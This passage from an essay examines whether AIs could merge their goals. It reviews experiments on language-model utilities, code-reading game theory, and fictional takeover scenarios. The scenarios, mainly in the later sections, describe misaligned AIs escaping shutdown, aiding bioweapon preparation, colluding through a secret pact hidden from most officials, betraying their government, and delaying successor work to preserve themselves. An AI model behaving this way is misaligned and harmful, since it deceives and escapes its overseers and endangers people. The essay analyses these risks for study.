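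Another objection is that AIs' ability to coordinate will grow gradually, and that humans will hand over control while AIs are only modestly better than humans at working together. Trade and law would still be useful then, and power would concentrate slowly enough for people to see the danger and pull back. Dai's defenders reply that gradual growth doesn't stop sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as one agent. Both arguments can be right because they concern different times. If humans still hold real power when AIs begin to merge, they can bargain for their own weight in the merged utility function. The running example starts later, when A and B have already left humans out.

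### Whether today's models have utilities to merge

A language model without an explicit utility function might still make choices that fit one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. The model had to choose the event it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

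They then gave every event an average utility and a spread. The further apart two averages are, compared with the spreads, the more reliably the model should choose the event with the higher average. They estimated these numbers from 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs and used them to predict choices on other pairs. The predictions were right 92.0 percent of the time for GPT-4o, against 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered at random. Larger models had more consistent preferences and came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

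Some of these results bear on Dai's proposal, which works only if networks have a part that evaluates outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear probes to read an event's utility from a model's internal activations. The probes did little better than chance on a model with one billion parameters, but on a 70-billion-parameter model they came close to matching utilities estimated directly from its choices. This is some evidence that larger networks contain an evaluation of outcomes that can be read, although removing it and using it in another system would be harder.

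The same researchers came nearest to a merger when they retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Because an assembly combines many people's preferences, the retrained model is a little like an AI that inherits the merged goals of many others. But the citizens were simulated by language models, and 90 percent agreement is far too coarse a measure to show whether a concern for humans with a weight of one millionth would survive the process.

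The models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. If that continued, A and B would have less to fight over, and they would be more likely to share both a concern for humans and any mistake in that concern. Larger models were also less willing to accept a future in which their own preferences had reversed. An AI might similarly resist a merger because it would change its preferences, unless it expected a war to be worse.

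### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues used the fitted utilities to measure how much of one thing a model would give up for another. They found that the value of saving N lives in a given country, or N members of a given species, often followed a logarithmic curve, a ln N + b. Setting two such curves equal gives an exchange rate. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. When asked directly, the model may deny ranking people this way.

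These exchange rates compare lives with other lives, so they don't measure ε, which compares human welfare with whatever else the AI wants. Mazeika and colleagues also note that the utilities of two models are not strictly comparable, because each model imagines its own starting point when it judges an event. A model that already believes somebody has cured cancer, for example, may assign little value to news of a cure. Two AIs trying to merge would therefore face the lack of a common scale as a practical problem.

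*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenged the finding about nationalities. GPT-4o valued lives from all the countries equally when it answered on a five-point scale with a neutral option, but the ranking returned on a four-point scale without one. Mazeika and colleagues had checked that the utilities stayed stable when the language, spelling, wording and labels of the questions changed, but they had not tested a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the problem is widespread: when 24 models could answer that they had no preference or that it depended, they did so in 48.2 to 100 percent of cases.

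Indifference is compatible with coherence, since a utility function can give two outcomes the same value. The criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4o prefers some nationalities to others, but it leaves open whether the model's stronger preferences are coherent, and newer experiments have produced conflicting results on that question.

### Newer tests of consistency

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is easy. They took 100 statements from the *Utility Engineering* list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so it should never choose a statement less often as the statement gets better.

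Averaged over 16 model configurations, the rate behaved this way in only 59.5 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1 percent with reasoning switched on. The test is strict, since a model fails if it chooses the fifth version 48 percent of the time and the fourth 50 percent, and the general trend was nearly always upward. But the models picked the better version 97.3 percent of the time when comparing two versions of the same statement directly, and still failed to apply this judgment consistently.

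Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Without reasoning, the small GPT-5.4 Nano scored 25.3 percent for coherence, the medium-sized Mini 54.1 percent and the full GPT-5.4 only 41.3 percent. Reasoning helped more than size, raising Nano to 58.2 percent. Models with reasoning were most consistent about life and species, at 89 percent, and much less consistent about religion and personal freedom. This gives some mild hope that a concern for living things would survive a merger intact.

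Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reached a more favourable conclusion about capability. They made 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose, so the choice had a consequence. More capable models had stronger preferences. Their preferences were also more consistent, in that they were less likely to prefer one question to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The link between capability and consistency weakened when the researchers left out models that strongly favoured an option because of its position, and for work tasks it was no longer statistically significant.

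Both groups may be right. Wang and colleagues compared models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. In *Incoherent Values?*, the clearest case of scale failing to make models more coherent came from different sizes of one model, and the smaller ones may have learned from the larger. The two groups also tested different things. A model can rank a list of tasks without contradiction and still respond erratically when one of the options improves.

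Wang and colleagues also found preferences that nobody seems to have trained on purpose. The models avoided tedious work, disliked tasks about real estate, and preferred abstract questions like those they wrote about when they could choose the topic. This fits Christiano's argument that training produces many messy preferences, which might include a small kindness towards humans, but it doesn't show that the models have that kindness.

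A merger also requires preferences that guide what an AI does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the consistent rankings, which predicted held-out choices with 94.4 percent accuracy across seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know what had been promised preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. When urged to try hard, the models produced work that won 76.8 percent of comparisons. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse.

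So a model can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest, whereas A and B are willing to fight over their goals. These experiments used models older than today's strongest, and they are weak evidence about whether future AIs will be like A and B. For now, a researcher who tried to average two models' utilities would have to smooth over many contradictory choices, and a concern with a weight of one millionth would probably be lost among them.

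### Agents that read each other's code

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their price limit secret, no bargaining procedure can in general guarantee every trade that would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidizes it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tested five frontier models in this situation across 15,000 negotiations. The models bargained over a single price, which is much simpler than agreeing on a whole utility function.

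AIs that could read each other's code might avoid the problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers players that are programs and can read each other's code before choosing. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate, but AIs from different developers would not be copies of each other, so this method would not work for them.

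FairBot is more flexible, because it cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both find the proof and cooperate.

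Transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

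Language models have made this more practical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent for ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84.2 percent of the time even after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict. In another experiment, agents wrote their own programs and revised them after seeing their opponents' code. Agents told to deceive wrote feints into their programs but did not do much better than their opponents.

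These programs are short, and the game forces each player to follow its program. The models that wrote them are neural networks whose own goals are hidden. Those hidden goals are less of an obstacle to a merger in Dai's version, because the AIs need to check only the successor, which they design together. Results like these would be relevant if the AIs could write the successor as readable code, but they would face the MRI problem again if it had to be another neural network.

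### Two fictional agreements

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, neither of the AIs that build Consensus-1 cares about humans, so it does nothing to protect them. Humans do better in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a second scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project.

In the story, Agent-4, from the leading American company, and Deep-2, from China, are misaligned. Elara-3, from another American company, turns out to be aligned. Agent-4 leaks copies of itself when the US government shuts it down, and more than a dozen other countries accept its offer to work for them. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of weapons in several countries, and Agent-4 helps terrorists prepare biological weapons. The two AIs still estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over, and Elara-3 is about to pull ahead of them, so they offer it a deal. They care little about Earth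 and will leave it to Elara-3 if Elara-3 shares the rest of the universe with them.

Deep-2 gets 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. The two misaligned AIs would probably lose a war, but they get more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and is risk-averse, like the humans it represents. This fits the finding in bargaining theory that a risk-averse party gets a smaller share.

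The three AIs design a new system, again named Consensus-1, to enforce the division. Officially, it enforces an arms-control treaty between governments, and only top US officials know about its other purpose. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, which takes nearly a year of manufacturing. In the meantime, the treaty shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and relies on physical inspections and mass surveillance. The AIs are fairly sure, but not certain, that Consensus-1 will honour their secret agreement, and it does. The Chinese government falls, betrayed by Deep-2. Humans settle the galaxies but get only a quarter of what they might have had.

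Humans keep a share because a powerful AI, backed by most of America's computing power, bargains for them. Any concern Agent-4 or Deep-2 has for humans plays no role. The humans' quarter of space is half a million times what they get in an equal merger of A and B when all the goals are logarithmic. The agreement also avoids the difficulty Dai saw for correctable AIs, because Elara-3 reports to the White House throughout and never combines its goals with anyone else's. The goals stay separate because Consensus-1 is an arbiter and the three AIs go on existing.

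The scenario's author says that the deal could just as easily have collapsed into a world war. The author chose the ending in which it holds partly because that was easier to work out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the group's war games. The story is a useful illustration of how AIs might secure an agreement. Early on, Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate because neither can seize power alone. Once that is no longer enough, they need an enforcer that all sides trust.

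Gatlen doubts that the AIs in *AI 2027* would trust each other, or even their own successors. Agent-4 builds its replacement, Agent-5, within a month, and Gatlen gives it only a 7 percent chance of being able to align a successor well enough in that time. Such an AI might delay the work to avoid making itself obsolete. Agent-5 then designs Consensus-1 with a weaker Chinese AI, which has no good way to tell whether Agent-5 is cheating. Gatlen compares this to the used car market, where buyers who can't recognize a bad car will pay less for every car. The weaker AI might demand so much compensation for the risk that the stronger one would refuse the deal.

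Gatlen suggests that the AIs might hold a lottery instead. Suppose a war would have a 50 percent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 percent chance of Agent-5 winning, and a 10 percent chance of the Chinese AI winning. They could agree to a lottery with a 20 percent chance of deleting Agent-5 and an 80 percent chance of deleting the Chinese AI. Each would double its chance of survival, and nobody would need to extract or combine their values.

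For humans, the lottery would be better than war but worse than a merger that preserved A's concern. If A were the weaker AI, humans' chance of having a protector would rise from 10 to 20 percent. Gatlen thinks even the lottery might fail, because each AI would have to be sure the loser was gone, and there would be no stronger third party to delete it.
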